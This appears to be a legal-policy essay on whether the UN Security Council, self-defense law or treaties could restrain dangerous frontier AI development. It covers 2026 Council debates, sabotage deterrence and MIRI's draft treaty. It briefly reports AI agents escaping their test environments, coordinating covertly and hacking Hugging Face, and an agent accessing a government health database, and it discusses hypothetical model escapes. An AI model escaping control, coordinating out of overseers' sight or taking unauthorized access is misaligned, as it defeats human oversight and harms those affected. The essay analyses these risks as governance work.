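The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies most openly. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as saying that the executives had told governments "in stark terms" that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", and that "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He planned to pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027. He did not propose that the Council write the rules, although Britain had first raised AI there. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further, saying that nations must urgently agree that humans always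 retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The American representative took a similar position in 2025 but dismissed worries about control as ideology, while Kratsios treated them as needing an answer.

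China's ambassador, Fu Cong, directed most of his criticism at the United States without naming it. He warned against countries "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". China wants every country to be free to choose its AI technology. Fu promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and called for equal attention to development and security. A year earlier, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, had urged governments to reach a consensus on global AI governance.

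China's two aims partly conflict. Once a developer has released a model openly, no government can recall it, so a later international limit on dangerous capabilities would be hard to enforce. Open models also spread the expertise that France was worried about. China can answer, as Delangue does, that keeping the technology in a few hands is also dangerous.

Russia's deputy ambassador took a narrower position, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He agreed that reducing the risks of AI means first of all keeping humans in control. But he said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Under a consensus rule, any participant can block the outcome, and talks between governments would presumably exclude AI companies.

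All five permanent members accept that AI carries risks, but they disagree about who should set the limits. France and Britain want common international standards, Russia wants national ones, and the United States opposes new global structures. China favors global governance in principle but fears that a Western group would write the rules. Liberia, an elected member with no large AI industry to protect, was more impatient. Its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

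### The incident deal and the November debate

The United States and China did reach an agreement that month, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The Center places it at one of three levels on which governments are now working, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own young institutions. The deal does not bind other governments, but it covers the one subject on which Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all asked for cooperation. It also shows that the United States, though opposed to global governance, will still make some agreements with a rival. It may make the Council seem less necessary to the two countries with the most advanced AI.

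In the General Assembly's general debate that September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

On November 24, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He named three dangers to peace: the use of AI in war, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race driven by commerce and rivalry between states. He called the possible integration of AI into the command of nuclear weapons a recipe for catastrophe.

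Guterres said the Council has a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing international peace. But for governing AI, he pointed to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both created by the General Assembly. The Dialogue is an annual meeting open to all countries.

### Whether the Council has called AI a threat to the peace

As of early December 2026, no resolution or presidential statement appears to have called AI or its development a threat to international peace and security. Security Council Report's August 2025 list of Council documents on AI contains no resolution and only one presidential statement, the optimistic Swiss one. Accounts of the three large meetings since then, in September 2025 and in September and November 2026, mention no adopted text.

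On September 11, 2026, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 2001 attacks, Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports tense negotiations, partly over new language on technology. The meeting dealt with militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. A passage on AI in such a statement would probably treat it as a tool of terrorists, and the Council has long regarded terrorism as a threat. It would not amount to a finding that a company or government threatens the peace by training a powerful model.

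Zhang (2026) notes in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the Council listed its AI meetings, including the one on September 23, under "Maintenance of international peace and security". (Zhang wrongly counts that meeting as the second time AI was formally on the agenda.) The Council uses this general heading for broad themes, so the heading does not show that the Council has determined AI to be a threat to peace. At the 2023 meeting, members adopted the agenda before anyone had spoken.

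Placing an item on the agenda is a procedural matter, which no permanent member can veto, whereas any of the five can veto an Article 39 determination. The heading therefore shows that members were willing to discuss AI in connection with peace, but not what they concluded. The Council debated climate change under the same general heading in December 2021, and Russia vetoed the draft resolution at that meeting even though it did not propose a determination.

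### New York University's diagnosis

The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a study written after the September 2 dialogue, calls the Council "aware but unwired" and identifies five gaps. The Council lacks regular access to technical expertise on AI, does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries, struggles to establish who is responsible for harm that AI has helped to cause, and makes too little use of AI in its own work. The fifth gap is that the meaning of AI for determinations under Article 39 remains "underdeveloped".

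The paper traces these gaps to the Council's design. Its founders meant it to respond to conduct that could be attributed to identifiable actors, while AI involves private companies, systems that are difficult to observe, and infrastructure that hides who did what. The paper is right that attribution is difficult, and this would be a serious obstacle to sanctions. It is a smaller obstacle to a finding that AI threatens international peace, because the Council called the extent of the Ebola outbreak a threat in 2014 without attributing it to anyone.

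They do not recommend a new committee or agenda item, since the permanent members would not agree to one. They want the Council to adapt what it has:

- regular briefings on AI
- routine attention to AI in its work on individual countries
- more use of expert bodies to monitor violations that technology makes possible
- a clearer account of how AI relates to threat determinations and to the Chapter VII measures that may follow
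- more use of AI in conflict prevention and peace operations, with safeguards

Briefings are the most realistic of these, because a Council president can arrange them and no permanent member can veto them. Expert monitoring is much less secure. Russia closed the North Korea panel in 2024, and China and Russia ended the Iran panel in the same month as France's AI meeting.

The proposal to clarify Article 39 is sensible but incomplete. The study covers the use of AI in conflicts, for targeting, cyberattacks, disinformation or evading sanctions. In those cases the Council can usually point to a familiar threat, such as a war or a terrorist group, and treat AI as something that makes it worse. Guidance written for wars would not resolve the different problem of a company training a dangerous system in a country at peace.

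The paper also argues that the debates themselves have legal value, because governments contribute to customary international law when they keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control" over weapons. Customary law grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. Such law may well develop for military AI, where many governments already use similar language. It is much less likely to develop for limits on developing AI, because the United States, which has some of the most advanced AI companies, has used the Council's meetings to reject international control.

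## Whether dangerous AI development fits Article 39 or self-defense

Suppose a company in State X is training an AI model more capable than any before it. Scientists in several other countries study the company's test results and conclude that the model could escape its developers' control and cause mass harm abroad. Their governments ask State X to stop the training. State X refuses, saying the model is safe and the company has broken no law. State Y, one of the alarmed governments, has aircraft that could destroy the company's data center.

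Milder escapes of this kind have already happened. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked the platform Hugging Face. On the day of the Council's September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. No government appears to have called either incident an armed attack.

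### Self-defense against a model in training

Training a model is not a use of force. State Y has not suffered an armed attack, because nothing has happened there whose scale and effects could be measured.

An escape might change that. If the model only read or copied data, as in the Australian incident, its actions would fall far short of an armed attack, since governments do not treat ordinary computer espionage as one. If the model cut off a country's electricity and thousands of people died, the effects could match those of a bombing, and many governments accept that a computer operation can then count as an armed attack. It probably would not matter that software had chosen the target, because the test concerns the gravity of the force and not how anyone decided to use it. A bigger difficulty is that no human may have intended an attack. In a 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian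 oil platforms, the International Court of Justice gave some weight to whether Iran had aimed at American ships in particular, and it is possible that no one aimed the escaped model at anything.

State Y would also have to show that the attack was attributable to State X. A private company's conduct counts as a state's own only if the state directs or controls it, or later adopts it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court held that the occupation became Iran's act once Iran's leaders endorsed it. State X has refused to stop the training, but it says an escape will never happen and has not endorsed one.

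Some governments avoid the problem of attribution by arguing that a victim may use force against a group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. State X is plainly unwilling to deal with the company. But the doctrine is controversial, and Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes it as applying where the group has already carried out an armed attack, which the company has not done.

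State Y would fare little better by claiming that an attack was imminent. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which ruled out a response in self-defense. They were considering a rival government's deliberate program. State Y's claim would be weaker against a private company that might cause an accident, because a government can at least plan an attack.

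Even if an attack were imminent, force would have to be necessary, and a bombing might not work. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, points out that people can copy or leak AI models around the world at minimal cost, so governments cannot physically secure them as they can fissile material. A strike early in training, before there is a finished model to copy, would be most likely to succeed, but State Y would then have the least evidence that the model was dangerous.

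The proportionality test would not restrain State Y much. It limits force to what is needed to stop the attack, but if the survival of humanity is at stake, almost any number of deaths in State X could seem acceptable.

### The best case for striking anyway

State Y's lawyers would probably begin with the size of the harm. A country can recover from most wars, but perhaps not from losing control of a system much more capable than its people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, and argues that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive self-defense.

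The lawyers could then argue that there would be no later chance to act. In 2017 the British government adopted a list of factors for judging imminence, drawn up by its former legal adviser Daniel Bethlehem. They include the likely scale of an attack and whether there will be another opportunity to stop it. Both seem to favor State Y, since no airstrike can stop a model that has copied itself across the internet. The lawyers could add that in a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain to occur. If State X or an ally could veto any Council action, State Y would also have no other recourse.

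The argument from the size of the harm would permit too much. The 10 percent figure concerns future AI in general, not this company's model, and a government allowed to act on such a loose estimate could also bomb a neighbor's virus laboratory. The Danube case does not support the argument either. Hungary pleaded necessity to excuse abandoning a construction project, not to excuse an attack, and the Court rejected the plea because the peril was too uncertain. Necessity cannot excuse aggression in any case.

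The last-chance argument is harder to answer. Israel made a similar argument about Osirak, but Iraq was years from a bomb and inspectors were visiting the reactor. An AI might escape within hours of the first clear sign of danger. The High-level Panel of 2004 wanted states to take distant threats to the Council partly because there would be time to do so, and that reasoning is weak here.

Even so, Bethlehem's factors help a government judge how close an expected attack is, but they assume that somebody intends to attack, and State Y has no evidence of that. Some scholars would loosen the rules to let states act against a latent danger from AI-controlled machines, but they concede that this is controversial. Under current law, bombing the data center could be illegal even if State Y is right about the danger.

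The governments that wrote the Charter considered and rejected a right to act alone when the Security Council is blocked. Every government would also have such a right, so China could use it against an American data center, and the United States against a Chinese one.

An older case fits the example better than any of these. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others. But the Court also held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when it swept the channel for mines three weeks later without permission. State Y may therefore have a good legal complaint against State X for ignoring a known danger, but no right to enter State X and remove the danger.

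### Sabotage short of force

State Y has options between a protest and an airstrike. Corn and Jensen argue in the Lieber Institute volume that it could sabotage AI development by cyber means, such as by corrupting training data, without using force in the legal sense. Such an operation might still break the separate rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. They think a carefully designed operation could comply with that rule too, though they do not recommend one.

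This matters because a well-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on sabotage. Rival powers would threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, which would give each side a reason not to race ahead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal, which is mainly a prediction about how states will behave, and uses "imminent" more loosely than lawyers do. A threat to corrupt data might be lawful, but a threat to bomb a data center would not be, because Article 2(4) bans the threat of force as well as its use.

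It is also doubtful that this kind of deterrence would work, as Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, identifies a key assumption, that rivals can see dangerous progress coming and interrupt it in time. In the example, State Y might have to choose between lawful sabotage that was too weak and effective force that was unlawful.

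### What the Council would have to find

To apply Article 39 to dangerous AI development, the Security Council would not have to find an attack, an attacker or a broken treaty. It called the extent of the Ebola outbreak a threat to the peace, although nobody had caused the outbreak on purpose. In a study of cyber issues, the research group Security Council Report (2026) writes that threats to peace may arise through "a line of code, an algorithmic process, or an autonomous action". This is the group's opinion, but nothing in Article 39 contradicts it.

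The Council could directly determine that continuing to train the model without adequate means of control was a threat to international peace, but members would then have to take a side in a scientific dispute.

Alternatively, the Council could determine that the confrontation over the model threatened the peace. It similarly based its 2006 finding on the tension that North Korea's nuclear test had caused. This approach would let members act without agreeing about the model, since State Y's preparations for an airstrike would be enough evidence. The drawback is that any government could create a threat to the peace by threatening to bomb its neighbor. The Council might also order State Y to stand down, which would be a reasonable first step.

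No government appears to have proposed any of the three resolutions that follow. Each adapts something the Council has already done.

### A demand to pause, modeled on Resolution 1696

In 2006 the Council demanded under Article 40 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research. It could likewise demand that State X stop training the AI model and suspend any work to improve it, keep the existing copies secure, and preserve its test records. It could ask for a report within thirty days and state that the pause did not prejudge State X's rights. Because the order would be provisional, the Iran demand is the best of the three models for a danger that experts still dispute.

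First, there is no agreed definition of what State X must stop. The Council could name the model and the data center, but the company could then train a successor elsewhere under another name. Most proposals for a general limit are instead based on the number of arithmetic steps used in training, called floating-point operations or FLOP. In a review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computation, and two of the researchers they cite would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. The Council could hardly pass new resolutions that often. It could leave revisions to a committee, but its sanctions committees work by consensus, so one member could block every change.

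The pause would also have no treaty basis, because no treaty limits the training of AI models. The order to Iran built on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on a step that the IAEA's board had already called necessary. The lack of a treaty would not make the order to State X unlawful, since the Council ordered North Korea to give up missiles that no treaty forbade. But it would probably lose the order some votes, and it would leave the Council without an agreed standard for State X to meet. The duty in the Corfu Channel case is too general to serve as that standard.

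No international agency can inspect AI companies and report violations to the Council the way the IAEA can in nuclear cases. The Council could create one, as it created UNSCOM for Iraq in 1991. Its inspectors could look for the thousands of specialized chips needed to train frontier models. However, many qualified inspectors would come from the inspected company's competitors or from foreign intelligence services, and UNSCOM's experience shows how easily such ties damage trust.

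Verifying a pause would be easier than establishing when it can end. Inspectors can check whether chips are idle, but Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Sanctions on Iraq lasted for years partly because nobody could confirm that its weapons were gone. A pause that could end only when someone proved the model safe might last just as long. Some supporters may want that, but they should say so in the text, because such a pause would not be a provisional measure.

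### Sanctions on State X, modeled on Resolution 1718

If State X ignored the demand, the Council could determine that there was a threat to the peace and act under Article 41. It could order State X to end the training and place all copies of the model under international control. It could require other states to stop supplying AI chips, chip-making machines and cloud computing, to freeze the company's foreign assets, and to bar its executives from traveling.

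An embargo on chips might work better than the nuclear embargo on South Africa, because South Africa mined and enriched its own uranium, while only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", qualities that make it well suited to an embargo. But State X could keep using the chips it already had, so an embargo would do more to prevent its next model than to stop its current one. An embargo also could not keep out better training methods.

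The Council would also need a list of banned goods. In 2006 it could use lists that nuclear and missile suppliers had already compiled. The closest equivalents for AI are the lists kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The group decides by consensus, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the lists.

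Before the Council imposed sanctions, North Korea had violated its inspection agreement and announced a nuclear test, and Iran had hidden an enrichment program for 18 years. State X has only refused a request, so sanctions would go further beyond precedent than a pause would. Sanctions could also hurt other countries if their hospitals or governments relied on the company's products. Someone would also have to investigate violations, and their mandate might not last long. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea expert panel in 2024, and Russia and China vetoed an extension for the restored Iran panel in 2026.

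### Duties on every state, modeled on Resolution 1540

The Council could instead require all states to control private AI developers. It might order states to adopt laws that require licenses for the largest training runs, make companies secure their models against theft, require prompt reports of serious incidents, and provide for tracking exports of advanced chips. The Council could then oblige State X to regulate the company without accusing the state of anything.

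This model suits the industry because companies, not governments, build most of the leading systems. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a Stanford University index in which industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models tracked in 2022. He thinks the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power rather than between East and West.

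Copying Resolution 1540's definition of a "non-State actor", however, would be a mistake. It covers any person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If State X's law simply does not forbid what the company is doing, the company is a non-State actor. The answer is less clear if State X has reviewed the training run and licensed it. On one reading, "authority" means acting on the state's behalf, so an ordinary license changes nothing, because a licensed business does not act for the government. On the other, a license for this particular activity is lawful authority, so the company falls outside the definition.

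The first reading is better, because the second would let any government exempt a company from the rules by licensing it. But the text does not rule out the second, and State X would have a strong incentive to adopt it. The problem would grow if governments began licensing frontier AI, as Stanciuc reports that Yoshua Bengio advised the Council in September 2026. A new resolution should avoid the term and cover every developer within a state's territory or under its control, whether licensed or not. It should also cover the government's own laboratories, because otherwise State X could avoid the rules by taking over the project.

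This model has different gaps from the other two. The Council would not need inspectors at once, because it could begin with national reports, as it did in 2004. It would still need to define dangerous AI development, because if each government chose its own definition, State X could set its threshold just above the company's AI model. The treaty gap would be much wider than in 2004, when the Council extended to private persons prohibitions that most governments had already accepted for themselves. No such prohibition exists for training a powerful AI model, so critics of Council legislation would have a stronger case than they did then.

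Several authors have proposed using Resolution 1540 itself, with narrower aims. In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) calls for expanding the resolution to cover AI's role in developing, spreading and misusing weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini is more concerned with AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones. She notes that the resolution never mentions AI, and suggests either updating it or adopting a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* draws lessons from the resolution for accountability in cyberspace.

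Punzi's proposal would be the easiest to justify, because the Council has already found that the proliferation of these weapons threatens the peace. Under the existing text, an autonomous drone specially designed to spread nerve agent is a "means of delivery", although a general-purpose model is not. But neither Punzi's proposal nor Nicolini's would help much with the company in State X, because the danger is that it will lose control of its own product, not that it is making a weapon or helping a terrorist.

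A new resolution would be safer than an amendment, since reopening Resolution 1540 would invite members to bargain over duties that already bind all states. The drafters could still borrow from its preamble, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces. The Council affirmed there that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation and that peaceful aims should not serve as a cover for proliferation. China and many developing countries would want a similar assurance about peaceful cooperation on AI.

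### Counting the votes

All three resolutions would need nine votes and no veto. In the Brookings Institution collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan writes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the world's top models. State X is therefore most likely the United States or China, and either could veto a pause or sanctions against itself.

A party to a dispute must abstain from voting only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, so in theory the Council could recommend a pause to the United States without facing an American veto. But Council members have barely enforced this rule for decades, and the recommendation would not be binding anyway.

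If State X were Britain or France, it could also use its veto. Both want common standards, but neither has offered to let the Council shut down one of its companies. If State X were an ally of a permanent member, the outcome would depend on how much that member feared the model. The Council could act most easily against a country with no powerful allies, but such a country is unlikely to have the most advanced AI company.

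A resolution imposing duties on all states looks slightly more likely to pass. Britain and France would probably vote in favor. Russia's preference for national controls, which Shang and Tan report, is close to the approach of Resolution 1540, which left each parliament to write its own laws. China would want a say in the text. The United States is the clearest opponent. It was the main sponsor of Resolution 1540 in 2004, so its position could change again, but no draft could pass while it was willing to use its veto.

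The Center on International Cooperation concludes that the Council mainly lacks the political will to adapt its machinery, rather than the machinery itself. That seems right about the use of AI in war. It is less true of dangerous models, because there is no existing inspection body to adapt, although the lack of political will is still the bigger obstacle.

The most plausible way past a veto is for the United States and China to agree first. They took a small step in that direction after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. The White House announced on September 25, 2026, that the two countries would set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Officials had also discussed giving early warning of potential threats. Sharing warnings is much easier than accepting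 limits, but it could help the two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous incident.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to Chan's collection, suggests that such an agreement might begin with the two countries keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from non-State actors, rather than limiting each other's AI development. A Council resolution along those lines could pass. But it would leave the leading American and Chinese companies free to continue while everyone else accepted new duties, and other governments would notice the imbalance. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven rich countries took part in all the international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred others took part in none.

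### The General Assembly and Uniting for Peace

If a veto blocked the Council, governments could turn to the General Assembly. In its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 3, 1950, the Assembly declared that it could recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members kept the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Either nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session, and no permanent member can veto the request.

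Under Uniting for Peace, the Assembly can only recommend measures, so State X could lawfully ignore its call for a pause. The 1950 resolution also limits recommendations of armed force to breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. If the company's model is only a threat to the peace, the resolution gives State Y no support for an airstrike.

Recommendations can still have practical effects. In May 1951, during the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials for China and North Korea. A similar recommendation to withhold AI chips from State X could work if the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them agreed with it. Those governments are mostly free to stop such sales already, but the Assembly's support would make it easier for them to act together. If State X were the United States, those governments would face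 heavy pressure to keep selling.

A General Assembly recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Large majorities are possible. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, though Russia did not comply. AI would probably divide governments more than the invasion did, because many developing countries worry more about being denied the technology than about losing control of it.

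The Assembly could be more useful for gathering evidence. In December 2016, while vetoes blocked the Council, it created a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria. It could set up a similar body to assess the company's model, and it could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on State X's duty to prevent harm abroad. Assad's government never let the investigators into Syria, and State X could keep experts out of the data center. But a credible public assessment would make it harder for State X to dismiss the danger or for State Y to exaggerate it.

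### Treaties that would fill the gaps

Treaties could supply much of what the Council lacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would first test frontier models, and only later monitor compliance and try out data center inspections. A separate agreement would control the most advanced AI chips. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require outside audits for training above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

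The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which some existing models already exceed, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict research that could advance AI toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

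The draft would give the Security Council a definition, a legal baseline and inspectors, at least for countries that joined. Those countries would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But each of these inspections would require consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries also run their own verification efforts.

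Article XII of the draft covers a case much like State X's. If there is credible evidence that any state or company is building superintelligence, a party may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The party must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterward.

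These safeguards are more detailed than anything in Article 51, and stating the threat openly could make it a better deterrent. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, raised the idea in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries enforcing a ban on frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

The legal basis of Article XII is weak, however. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, but a treaty cannot turn AI training into an armed attack for countries that have not joined it. Its parties might be able to consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. If State X stayed out, the treaty would give State Y no right to bomb it. State X would not be bound by the parties' promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression. Bombing its data center could be an armed attack, which would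 give State X its own right of self-defense.

The cited precedents do not solve this problem. The sanctions on Iran had the Council's authority. The Stuxnet worm, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programs without the Council's authority, but not that the law allows them to.

The emergency exception is also wide, because supporters of a strike would nearly always say that time was short. The appeal to the Council could therefore become optional in the cases that mattered most. The drafters could require the Council's authorization for military action against a country outside the treaty, and limit unilateral action by parties to sanctions and to sabotage that falls short of force. That would make Article XII consistent with the Charter, but it would also make military action subject to the veto, which the drafters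 presumably wanted to avoid.
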